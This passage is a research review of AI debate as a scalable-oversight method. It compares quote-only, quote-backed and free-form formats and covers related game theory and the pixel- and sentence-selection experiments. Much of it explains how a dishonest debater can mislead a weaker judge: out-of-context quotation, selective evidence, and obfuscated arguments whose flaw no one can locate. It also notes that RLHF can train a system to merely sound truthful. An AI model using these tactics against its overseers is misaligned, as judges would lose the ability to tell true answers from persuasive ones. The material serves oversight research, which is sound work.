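# Quotation and free argument in AI debate: which helps human judges find the truth

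## How a judged debate works and what the arguers may say

AI debate is a method for getting dependable answers from AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Two debaters defend opposite answers to a question before a judge who knows less about it than they do. The judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. The debaters may be AI systems, though in many experiments people stand in for them. Some experimenters also replace the human judge with an AI model.

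Methods like debate are needed because of the way developers train AI assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a system's outputs, and training then pushes the system towards the outputs they rated highly. This works while the raters can recognise a good answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell a true answer from a plausible false one, training teaches the system to sound truthful whether or not it is. The wider problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is how to keep human supervision accurate when systems know more than their supervisors.

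Experiments differ widely in what debaters may present to the judge. In some, debaters can only show passages from a trusted text. In others, they argue in their own words, with or without evidence that the judge can rely on.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a game for training AI systems. Two agents are given a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner under an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and the system learns by playing against itself, as programs for chess and Go have done. After training, the developers can skip the debate and ask the system for its answer directly, since it has learnt which answers can be defended against an opponent.

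The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge leans back towards her. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bob's answer had already beaten her first one. The judge never hears about beaches, temperatures or dozens of other considerations, because the two agents, each looking for the other's weakest point, follow a single line of argument to its end.

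Debate depends on an assumption that Irving and colleagues state as their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where that holds, an opponent will probably expose an agent that opens with a falsehood, so the winning policy is to give the true answer and defend it well. Where lies are easy to tell and hard to expose, the same training rewards whatever persuades the judge. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question to test in each setting.

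The theoretical grounds for hope in debate come from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. In the theoretical model, a fast but limited program $H$ replaces the human judge, reading a question $q$ and answering yes or no. Alone, the program can settle only easy questions. If a strong agent may give it a supporting statement $x$, it can settle any question whose answer has a proof short enough for it to check. The condition is $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, meaning that some $x$ makes the program answer yes. If an opponent may then reply with $y$, the condition becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, meaning that some $x$ makes the program answer yes whatever the reply. Each further turn adds another $\exists$ or $\forall$. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead this limited judge to the right answer on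 every problem in PSPACE, a large class that includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. This is only an analogy for debate with human judges, since the theorem requires debaters who never miss a refutation and a judge who always gets the last, simplest step right.

Human judges may pick the wrong side. A judge has opinions about the claim before reading any argument, and may side with a falsehood that fits them no matter what the other debater produces. Some questions also depend on many weak pieces of evidence, and a debate that follows a single line of argument handles those badly unless the judge knows how to weigh a summary. Irving and colleagues raised both worries and left them to later experiments. The only test for which they gave figures had no human judge. It was a game in which programs revealed pixels of handwritten digits to another program.

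In the game proposed in 2018, the agents choose what to defend and may even agree, so nobody has to lie. In later experiments, the experimenters usually assign the sides, so that a correct-side debater defends the true answer and an incorrect-side debater defends a false one. Irving and colleagues recommended this for tests, especially those with human debaters, who might otherwise both tell the truth out of habit. Each debate then directly tests whether a judge can tell the true answer from the false one.

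### What the debaters may show and say

In the holiday example, Bob says that an expedited passport takes two weeks, and the judge believes him. If Alice had answered that it takes two months, the judge would have had only one agent's word against the other's until someone produced the passport office's own notice. Irving and colleagues address this problem for questions that come with more material than a judge can read. They let the debaters reveal small parts of the material, provided that a revealed part cannot be a lie. They remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never shown.

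Experimenters have since applied that condition strictly, partly or not at all. An invented example illustrates the range. The debaters have read a short story, which the judge has not, in which a woman named Ines sells her fishing boat. The question is why she sells it. The true answer is that she needs money to pay off her brother Tomas's debt, and the false answer is that a storm has left her afraid of the sea.

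In a quote-only debate, the debaters show passages from the story and add no words of their own. The debater on the correct side shows the line "The bank had the buyer's money by noon, and Tomas slept that night." The debater on the incorrect side shows "'I will never set foot on her again,' said Ines, still shaking." The judge sees only these lines and has to work out or guess who Tomas is and whether "her" means the fishing boat.

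In a quote-backed debate, both sides write freely and attach quotations that software has checked against the story. The incorrect-side debater now writes that Ines nearly drowned and swore off sailing, and attaches the line about never setting foot on her again. The correct-side debater replies that Ines is talking about the island ferry, weeks before the sale, and attaches the sentence just before it: "The ferry had rolled all the way from the island." The judge still reads claims that may be false, but can check each one against words that are certainly in the story.

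In free-form debates, debaters can write what they like without having it checked against a source, though in some of these debates they do give citations. The incorrect-side debater might write that Ines's fear is plain from the harbour scene on page 14. A judge with the book and enough time could check this, but otherwise the judge learns only that the debater was willing to name a page. The same is true of references to medical studies or news reports in debates about the real world.

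With no citations either, the incorrect-side debater can make up a conversation in which Ines tells her sister that she dreams of drowning. The correct-side debater can say that the story contains no such conversation, but the judge has to decide which debater sounds more believable. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) describe this as a limitation of their quote-backed results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They say that without verified evidence, an incorrect-side debater could invent a story in which the false answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

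### How software checks a quotation

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, software checked quotations with a crude text match. An AI debater put markers around the words it offered as a quotation. The software removed punctuation from the passage and the story, converted both to lower case, and searched the story for the passage. It labeled the passage verified if it found a match and unverified if it didn't. If a debater used ordinary quotation marks instead of the markers, the software ignored the passage, and the researchers told AI judges to treat it as unverified. Human judges saw verified passages in green and unverified ones in yellow. Under the researchers' first instructions, an AI judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones.

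Michael and colleagues used human debaters for their main experiment and likewise highlighted verbatim excerpts for the judge. They also listed the excerpts beside the debate in story order, which restores a little of the context that quoting removes. Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, including at most 250 of quotation, so a full round revealed up to 1.8% of an average-length story.

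In Ines's case, the exact-match rule accepts "the bank had the buyers money by noon" despite the missing apostrophe, but rejects "the bank had received the buyer's money by noon", which differs from the story only in wording. When a quotation is labelled as verified, the judge can therefore be certain that its words appear in the source in that order.

A verified quotation can still be taken out of context. Suppose the story also contains the sentence "Nobody in the harbour believed that Ines was afraid of the sea." A debater can quote only the last six words and have them labelled verified, because they match the text exactly. Since the software ignores punctuation, a debater could also present a neighbour's question, "Ines is afraid of the water?", as a statement. Debaters also choose which passages to show, so one who quotes the passage about Ines shaking need not quote the one about the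 bank. Even a complete and fairly chosen passage may not support the claim beside it, since Ines could be frightened of storms and still sell her boat for the money.

In one of Khan and colleagues' transcripts, the question was what part a character named Teena plays in the first two chapters of a story. The false answer was that she goes on a hike during which her neighbour Eddie teaches her about isotopes, and its defender quoted Eddie explaining uranium atoms at some length. Eddie does give that explanation, but at dinner after the hike. The debater defending the true answer pointed this out and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The judge chose the true answer with 85% confidence. The correction came from an opponent who had read the same story and could say where the passage belonged, and the quotation check contributed nothing to it.

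### Hidden texts and QuALITY

To test any of these rules, experimenters need to know the right answer and have debaters who know more than the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters a source that the judge cannot see, so that their extra knowledge substitutes for better reasoning. Most of the quoting experiments use such a hidden text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call the restriction artificial. This criticism is reasonable, because future AI systems will probably differ from their judges in reasoning as well as in what they have read, and quoting a passage cannot make up for a reasoning step that the judge is unable to follow.

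The hidden text usually comes from QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!), a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents that Pang et al. published in 2022. Crowdworkers read a whole document and wrote questions with four answers each. Other workers then tried the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the document. The hard subset contains questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong and readers with unlimited time got right. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both narrowed it further to questions that need more than a sentence or two of context. Each debate pits the correct answer against the "best distractor", the wrong answer that careful readers marked as most tempting.

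Both teams also used only science fiction stories, mostly from old magazines, because judges were unlikely to know the plots already. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for a probability before any argument, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%. These judges had almost no prior belief to overcome, whereas someone judging a claim about vaccines or the climate usually does.

### What to compare a judge's accuracy with

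To tell whether debates help, we have to compare judges' accuracy with the unaided baseline, which is the accuracy of judges who see the question and the answers but no arguments or quotations. Suppose that judges choosing between two answers are right in 80% of debates. If unaided judges score 50%, the debates added 30 percentage points. If they score 78%, the debates added almost nothing, and if they score 85%, the debates made judges less accurate. The baseline has to be measured because it can differ from the 50% expected from guessing. Even on Khan and colleagues' filtered questions about obscure stories, unaided human judges reached 60%, presumably because the wording of the answers hints at the right one. On questions about real events, the relevant starting point is what the judges already believed.

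Some experimenters also measure a ceiling, the accuracy of judges who can read the whole source, and report how much of the distance a debate covers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy with debate} - \text{unaided accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with the source} - \text{unaided accuracy}}$$

With 80% after debate, 60% unaided and 90% with the source, the debate has recovered two thirds of the gap.

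Comparing debate with the unaided baseline cannot show whether the second debater helped, since one expert with quotations might have informed the judge just as well. Michael and colleagues therefore introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may question the expert before deciding. The answer is assigned at random, so it is wrong half the time. The consultant may write and quote twice as much as a debater, which keeps the amount of material per round equal. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a persuasive expert has no opponent and no commitment to the truth, and the consultant is wrong more often than an ordinary AI assistant would be.

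Consultancy is easy to beat for the same reason. A judge who trusts every consultant scores 50%, and an average of 75% may combine 95% with honest consultants and 55% with dishonest ones. Kenton and colleagues think the even split between honest and dishonest consultants probably makes consultancy a weak baseline, and they also ran an "open" form in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If a debate beats consultancy but not the unaided baseline, the judges would have done as well without any arguments.

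Accuracy also leaves out how sure the judges were. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success: a well-calibrated judge who says 80% on a hundred occasions is right on about eighty of them. It has practical value, because a judge whose doubts are reliable can set the doubtful cases aside. Michael and colleagues encouraged it by scoring each judge as

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

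where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ the number of times the judge asked for another round. Take a judge who is privately 70% sure. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of about −0.88 before the charge for extra rounds. Reporting 95% gives about −1.35, because the rare heavy loss outweighs the frequent small gain, so the honest report pays best. Khan and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over many judgements. At 85% confidence a judge scores 0.02 when right and 0.72 when wrong, and lower is better. The Brier score mixes calibration with knowledge, however: someone who gives 50% to every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.25.

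## Why a checked quotation and an assertion inform a judge differently

A debater can write that Ines nearly drowned whether or not the story says so, but a verified quote can only show words that the story contains. Economists have studied both situations since the early 1980s, usually with a seller, a lobbyist or an expert adviser in the debater's place. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this theory into models of cheap talk, where the informed party can say anything without penalty, and models of verifiable disclosure, where they can withhold information but cannot lie.

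### Talk that costs nothing

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cheap talk between a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. They found that in every equilibrium, where neither party can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth.

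Suppose an engineer knows how worn a bridge is on a scale from 0 to 100. The council thinks every value equally likely and wants to spend an amount equal to the wear, while the engineer always wants it to spend 10 more than that. If the council believed exact figures, she would add 10 to each, so it cannot believe them. It can believe her if she says only "below 30" or "above 30", and it then spends 15 or 65, the middle of the interval. When the wear is exactly 30, she would like the council to spend 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. She prefers 15 when the wear is lower and 65 when it is higher, so she has no reason to mislead. If she wanted 25 or more above the true figure, the council could learn nothing even from a message this crude.

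According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything if it wants the same thing as the receiver, but if their interests are directly opposed, the receiver does no better than with meaningless messages.

Each debater tries to win whether or not its answer is true. If a sentence reliably persuaded the judge, debaters on both sides would use it, and it would no longer indicate which answer is true. When the judge can't check anything, both debaters can make the same statements whichever answer is true, so the result cannot depend on the truth.

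Judges in real debates usually have more to go on. They may know some of the facts or notice a contradiction, and the case for debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But an unchecked assertion informs a judge only to the extent that these other factors help, and they vary by judge and question.

### Evidence that can be withheld but not forged

A verified quote is informative because the debater on the wrong side may not have one to show. According to the standard argument about disclosure, withholding evidence is informative too. Suppose a seller has a certificate that grades a car from 1 to 10 and can show it or hide it. A seller with a 10 will show it. Buyers then know that a hidden grade is 9 at most, so a seller with a 9 will show it too, and so on down the scale. A buyer who reasons this way assumes that a hidden grade is a 1, and so learns the grade even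 from a single self-interested seller.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined whether competition between parties with a stake in a decision brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker reasons strategically and knows both what the parties want and which facts matter. If the decision-maker lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

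Debaters' interests are certainly opposed, and the judge of a hidden text is poorly informed. The car buyer knows that a certificate exists, but a judge who has not read Ines's story does not know that it contains a line about the bank, and so cannot hold it against a debater for leaving the line out. The opponent has read the story and can quote the line.

Selective quotation also gets easier as the source gets longer. Suppose a text has ten relevant passages, each with an independent 0.7 probability of supporting the true answer. The defender of the false answer will have at least one helpful passage with probability $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%, so the judge learns almost nothing from a single favourable quotation chosen by the debater. A passage that the judge named in advance would support the true answer 70% of the time. Fishman and Hagerty (1990) studied a similar problem, in which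 one speaker may show one signal. The best rule ranks the signals beforehand, so that if the speaker shows the fourth, the listener infers that the first three were unfavourable. A judge who has not read the story cannot rank its passages, so this rule cannot be used with hidden texts.

### Five aspects and two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, built a model small enough to count the judge's errors. The judge chooses between two outcomes. Each of five aspects favours one outcome, and the outcome favoured by at least three is correct. This gives $2^5 = 32$ possible states. Two debaters know all five aspects, and each wants a particular outcome regardless of the state. A debater can show that an aspect favours their own side, but cannot falsely claim that it does.

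If a debater could show three aspects, the judge would never go wrong. Glazer and Rubinstein assumed the judge has time for only two arguments in total, and looked for the procedures and decision rules that produce the fewest errors.

| Procedure | States in which the judge errs, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater wins by showing any two aspects | 10 |
| One debater shows two aspects, best rule | 4 |
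| Both debaters show one aspect at the same time, best rule | 5 |
| One debater shows an aspect and the other replies with one, best rule | 3 |
| One debater claims three aspects and the other may disprove one | 0 |

Under the simplest rule, a debater wins by showing any two favourable aspects. They then win whenever they should, but also in the 10 states where exactly two aspects favour them. The judge does better by requiring both aspects to come from the group {1, 2, 3} or both from {4, 5}. A debater with three favourable aspects always has such a pair, while a debater with only two has one in just four of those 10 states.

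When the debaters speak at the same time, the best rule leaves the judge with an even chance of being wrong in ten states, which Glazer and Rubinstein count as five errors. When the debaters speak in turn, the best rule errs in three states. This rule specifies which replies count, so that, for example, only aspect 2 answers aspect 1 and only aspect 4 answers aspect 3. If a debater cannot give the required reply, the judge learns that the aspect needed for it favours the other side, even though nobody has shown that aspect.

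An opponent therefore reduces the errors from four to three, but only if the judge applies a rule that nobody would think of in ordinary life. Glazer and Rubinstein also considered rules that people could state in plain words. They imagined a debate about whether education has improved in five capital cities, two of them in the Far East. Under one such rule, a debater must answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the Far East. The judge then errs in seven states. If a single speaker must instead show two cities from the same group, the judge errs in only four. Whether an opponent helps therefore depends on how the judge interprets the reply.

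Some evidence suggests that people read replies this way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv which city would best counter bad news from Bangkok, given equally good evidence about Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila. When the bad news came from Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. Distance has no bearing on the question, but a debater who passes over the nearest city seems to admit that the news from there is bad too. The groups were small, and Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments.

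In the last row of the table, debaters may make unproven claims. The first debater names three aspects as favourable, and the opponent wins by proving that one of them is not. A debater with three favourable aspects can name those, but one with fewer has to include a false one, which the opponent can disprove. The judge so never errs, although at most one aspect has been proved. Lipman and Seppi (1995), whose work Glazer and Rubinstein summarise, likewise found that a judge can learn a lot from a little proof when the judge believes a party unless the opponent refutes its claim. Quote-backed debate has the same structure, since debaters may claim what they like and can rebut claims with evidence. The models therefore give a reason to allow free argument alongside quotations.

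In all these procedures, though, the judge knows how much each piece of evidence counts. An aspect that favours one side is exactly one fifth of the case. A judge who reads a quotation isn't told how much it should count, and a genuine passage can still support the wrong answer.

### A worked example with misleading quotations

An invented example shows how much depends on whether debaters can answer a misleading quotation. Suppose the correct-side debater has a supporting quotation with probability 0.9, and the incorrect-side debater has a misleading one with probability 0.6. The example assumes the following:

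- There are two answers, and the judge starts out thinking them equally likely.
- Nobody can forge a quotation, and every debater who has a helpful one shows it.
- Whether one side has a quotation is independent of whether the other does.
- The judge cannot tell a supporting quotation from a misleading one by reading it.
- The judge guesses when both sides quote or neither does, and otherwise sides with the debater who quoted.

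In consultancy, the expert defends the true answer half the time. The judge accepts the expert's answer if it comes with a quotation and rejects it otherwise. Accuracy is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65.$$

In a one-round exchange, both debaters show what they have and neither replies. Only the correct side has a quotation in 36% of cases, and the judge gets these right. Only the incorrect side has one in 6%, and the judge gets these wrong. The judge guesses in the remaining 58%, so accuracy is

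$$0.36 + 0.5 \times 0.58 = 0.65.$$

The two results agree because accuracy in both cases is one half plus half the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. A second debater who only adds a quotation therefore doesn't improve accuracy, provided that the consultant's judge draws the right conclusion when the consultant has no quotation. A quotation should raise the judge's confidence in the consultant's answer only from 50% to 60%, while its absence should lower it to 20%. A judge who misses this and guesses when there is no quotation is right in 57.5% of consultancies. The same judge would reach 65% in the exchange, where competition makes up for the judge's lack of sophistication by allowing a comparison of the two sides.

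Now let the debaters reply. Both sides have a quotation in 54% of cases. Assume that in 70% of these the correct-side debater can expose the misleading quotation by quoting its context, and that the judge always recognises the exposure. Assume also that the incorrect-side debater can never do this to a genuine quotation, and that no exposure happens when only the incorrect side quotes. Then accuracy is

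$$0.36 + 0.7 \times 0.54 + 0.5 \times (0.3 \times 0.54 + 0.04) \approx 0.84.$$

The whole 19-percentage-point gain comes from replies to misleading quotations. If the debater on the incorrect side could make genuine quotations look out of context just as often, accuracy would fall back to 65%.

For free argument without a source, we can assume that the judge learns nothing from an assertion alone. If the judge can't check anything, accuracy is 50%. If the judge can check a decisive point unaided in 30% of cases and guesses in the rest, accuracy is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$, the same as for quotations without replies. To match the 84%, the judge would have to check a decisive point unaided in about 68% of cases. A knowledgeable judge may therefore do as well with free argument as an ignorant one does with quotations, and results on which format is better can easily differ between experiments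 with different judges and questions.

### Long arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The example assumes that the correct-side debater has a fixed probability of being able to expose each error. An incorrect-side debater who writes freely can try to lower that probability. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes this happening in their tests with human debaters and judges, mainly on physics problems. The debater with the wrong answer could often construct a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

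Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes. Nobody has found the primes, although a quick test shows that they must exist. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, arguing that it has none below some value $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number. If the honest debater picks one anyway, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and makes the same argument about the two parts.

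Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that testing for primes is easy and finding them is hard. They also describe a general recipe for defending a false claim $F$. The debater picks a related statement $A$ that has about an even chance of being true, and argues for "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false. Splitting each in the same way gives four statements, one of which is false. After five rounds there are 32 statements, and an opponent who challenges one at random has about a 3% chance of finding the error.

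The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look just like dishonest ones. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out the honest argument for one of their physics questions, they had about 30 steps with less than half of it expanded, and a single bad step could have undermined the conclusion. The judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls sound and the other says must contain a mistake. Whether or not it does, nearly every step the judge checks turns out to be correct.

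Barnes and Christiano showed that people can build such arguments, but not how often these arguments win. They published examples without accuracy figures and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. They also thought the tactic less clearly useful in unstructured debates, where a dishonest debater can already be ambiguous, change the subject or misread the opponent.

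### Prover-estimator debate

Requiring debaters to write out a complete argument that a human can check could avoid the problem, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument may be far too long for even an AI system to produce. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules, under which the debate still follows one branch of a long argument.

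The prover, Alice, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, does not have to find the false one. He only gives a probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she says is wrong and states whether it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until a human judge can settle what is left. In the final round Alice's reward is

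$$a\,(v - \hat p),$$

where $\hat p$ is Bob's probability, $v$ is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if false, and $a$ is $+1$ if Alice said that Bob was too low, $-1$ if she said too high and 0 if she accepted his figure. Bob loses what Alice gains. Earlier rounds reward Alice for predicting inconsistencies between Bob's successive estimates, and the stakes rise as the debate goes on.

Suppose Alice hides one false statement among ten, and neither she nor Bob can tell which it is. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same again with ten more subclaims, he is off by about 0.01. In the older form of debate, Bob lost if he could not find Alice's error, but under the new rules Alice gains almost nothing unless she can find an error in Bob's probabilities.

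Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can avoid losing to Alice on average, with computing effort comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win only if she can correctly answer every subclaim the debate might reach and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if changing each subclaim with probability at most $\varepsilon$ changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for some modest number $\rho$.

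Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, removing the majority would require reversing a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so $\rho$ is 4. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, contrast this with a claim that rests on 50 papers out of 99. One bad paper would overturn it, so $\rho$ is 50. When an argument is this fragile, Bob can reject a true conclusion while doubting each piece of evidence only slightly. Alice then has no large error to point to, and the protocol rejects her correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake, since the rules provide no way to distinguish a true fragile argument from a false one. The clearest example of a true argument that would be rejected is a mathematical proof, because every step has to hold.

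The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's strategy may have to be adapted to Alice's, which makes training harder. A version dated July 2026 corrects an error in the earlier preprint's main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

Li and colleagues remove the first two limits with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob may object that Alice's argument is too fragile, and she loses if he can show it. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities fitted to the structure of the argument. If Alice lies in saying that two thirds of the studies are favourable, at least a quarter of her claims that a study is favourable must be false, so each random pick has at least a one in four chance of exposing her. Honesty is then the best strategy for both debaters on every question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol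 that treats human judgement purely as a source of answers can do substantially better, so debate still cannot handle fragile arguments unless researchers assume more about how people judge.

These proofs assume that the human judge's final verdict is correct, and they don't test whether people can reliably judge the last, small claim.

### The step from quotation to answer

A quotation can end an argument. If the question is whether the bank received money on the day of the sale, the line "The bank had the buyer's money by noon" nearly settles it, and the incorrect-side debater cannot split the question into further claims. Most questions in the quoting experiments cannot be settled this way. To learn why Ines sold her boat, the judge has to combine passages about a debt, a brother and a frightening ferry crossing.

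Barnes and Christiano encountered a version of this difficulty before they identified obfuscated arguments. A debater could make a series of true claims that were misleading together, and because the opponent had to challenge one claim at a time, there was nothing false to attack. They fixed this by letting the opponent dispute whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer. The debater defending the correct answer can raise that objection in a sentence in a quote-backed debate, but in a quote-only debate can only show more passages and hope that the judge sees the connection. But quote-only rules also keep out long written arguments with a hidden flaw.

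Under quote-backed rules, a debater defending the wrong answer could still write a long chain of reasoning with a verified quote at every step and one bad inference. This is probably hard to get away with when the source is a short story, because the opponent has read the whole text and can look up each passage. When a reader suggested that debaters write out their full arguments and quote from each other's, Barnes and Christiano agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down. The same limit applies to sources, since an opponent can search a story of a few thousand words for the missing context but may not be able to search a large company's records or a whole scientific literature.

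A judge's answer is also more stable when several passages support it. If a dozen separate passages show that Ines needed money, misreading one does little harm. But if the answer depends on whether "her" means the boat or the ferry, it is only as reliable as that one inference, even if the software has verified the quotation.

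## Arguers who can only reveal evidence

In 2018, AI systems were far from arguing as well as people, so Irving and colleagues tested debate without language by having debaters reveal parts of a picture. A year later, another team had debaters pick sentences out of a passage. These results are useful here because the debaters could not add any words of their own to the evidence. Both teams used models that are tiny by today's standards, and the results are otherwise mostly of historical interest.

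### Revealing the pixels of a digit

The pictures come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Both debaters see the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, receives only the pixels they reveal. First, one debater announces the true digit and the other announces a false one. They then take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has six, or four in a harder version. A debater may choose any pixel that belongs to the pen stroke, but cannot misreport it. The judge then scores how well the pixels fit each announced digit, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins.

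Irving and colleagues trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels before the debates and left it unchanged during them. To keep training it, they would have had to supply the right answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has them. A search program chose the debaters' moves, so the debaters needed no training. Before each move, it tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge's scores to find the most persuasive pixel.

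Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with an image of a 5 that Alice claims is a 6. She reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which would fit a 6. Bob reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none, and the judge picks 5.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, false answer not fixed | Debate, both answers fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
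| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The table gives the judge's accuracy. In the third column, the debater on the incorrect side does not have to name a digit. The judge chooses among all ten digits, and that debater wins if the choice is wrong. The debater can suggest an 8 at first and switch to a 3 if the opponent's pixels make that easier. Requiring the debater to commit to one false answer in advance prevented such switches and raised accuracy by 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and 25.5 with four.

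The experiment's best-known result is the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the two figures come from different tasks. The judge chose among ten digits when the pixels were random (59.4%) and between only two when the answers were fixed (88.9%). The second task was harder than a single two-way choice, because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible false digits and gave the incorrect side the win if any false digit won. However, the correct-side debater could choose different pixels against each one. The rise from 59.4% to 74.4% is a fairer measure of the effect of choosing the pixels, since the judge had ten options both times.

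The order of play also mattered. With six pixels and no fixed false answer, the correct side won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. With fixed answers, the difference was only three percentage points.

Most of the successful lies were 8s and 9s. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only ink. An 8 has strokes where a 5 has none, so the best reply would be to show an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, which the rules didn't allow. Quotations have the same weakness because they can show what a story contains but not that something is missing from it.

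Irving and colleagues compared debate with random pixels, not with a single helpful expert, so their figures cannot show whether having an opponent helped. In a later forum post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, researchers repeated the game and added consultancy. They divided each image into 36 cells, showed the judge four, and let the consultant choose which answer to defend. They measured how often the consultant, or the first debater, defended the true answer.

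When the judge was trained only on random cells and the debaters played as well as possible, debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points across six sets of images. But it never beat a much simpler method by more than 2.9 points. That method averaged the judge's verdicts over every possible selection of four cells, so nobody had to choose them. When the researchers instead trained the judge on the selections that each method produced, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. On handwritten digits, with a judge that was given the announced answers, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best version of debate 94.1%.

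The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly stopped the first debater from finding rare selections of cells that fool an unprepared judge. This protection could still help human judges, who are rarely trained on thousands of debates. Results with pixels are a poor guide to results with text because, according to the post, random cells of an image reveal a good deal about the whole, while random lines from a book rarely answer a particular question.

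### Choosing sentences from a passage

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) had debaters reveal sentences instead of pixels. They assigned one debater to each possible answer to a multiple-choice reading-comprehension question. Each debater picked the sentences from the passage that most convinced a judge model, a program trained to answer such questions.

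The questions came from two collections of English exams for Chinese students. RACE has written passages and four answers per question, and DREAM has dialogues and three answers. The teachers who set these exams wrote the wrong answers to look plausible, which the experiment required. On an earlier dataset, SQuAD, the debaters had learnt to convince the judge model only of correct answers, because the passages contained no evidence for the wrong ones.

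Some debaters worked by search. They tried every sentence in the passage and kept the one that gave their answer the highest probability:

$$s^{*} = \underset{s}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; p(a \mid E \cup \{s\}, Q, A)$$

Here $a$ is the debater's assigned answer, $E$ the sentences already chosen, $Q$ the question, $A$ the list of possible answers, and $p$ the judge model's probability. The simplest judge models only compared the words of the passage with the words of the answer. The best were two sizes of BERT, an early language model. Given the whole passage, the larger BERT answered 69.4% of RACE questions and 64.9% of DREAM questions correctly, so even the best judge models were mediocre at reading comprehension.

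Other debaters were themselves BERT models, trained to predict what the search would find. One version predicted which sentence the search would choose, another the probability that each sentence would produce, and a third the change in that probability. None of this training required the right answers, so the debaters learnt what convinces the judge model, whether or not it was true.

On RACE, human readers found sentences chosen by trained debaters, which predict what will sway the judge model, more convincing than sentences found by search. Perez and colleagues offer a possible explanation. A search can find a sentence that sways the judge model for no good reason. For example, one RACE question asks for an earlier name of Yueyang Tower, which was South Tower. The debaters for "Xianmei Tower" and "Sanzui Tower" each found a sentence that made the judge model choose their answer, although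 neither sentence was evidence for it. Such effects are hard to predict, so a trained debater is less likely to choose these sentences.

### Readers who saw one side's sentence

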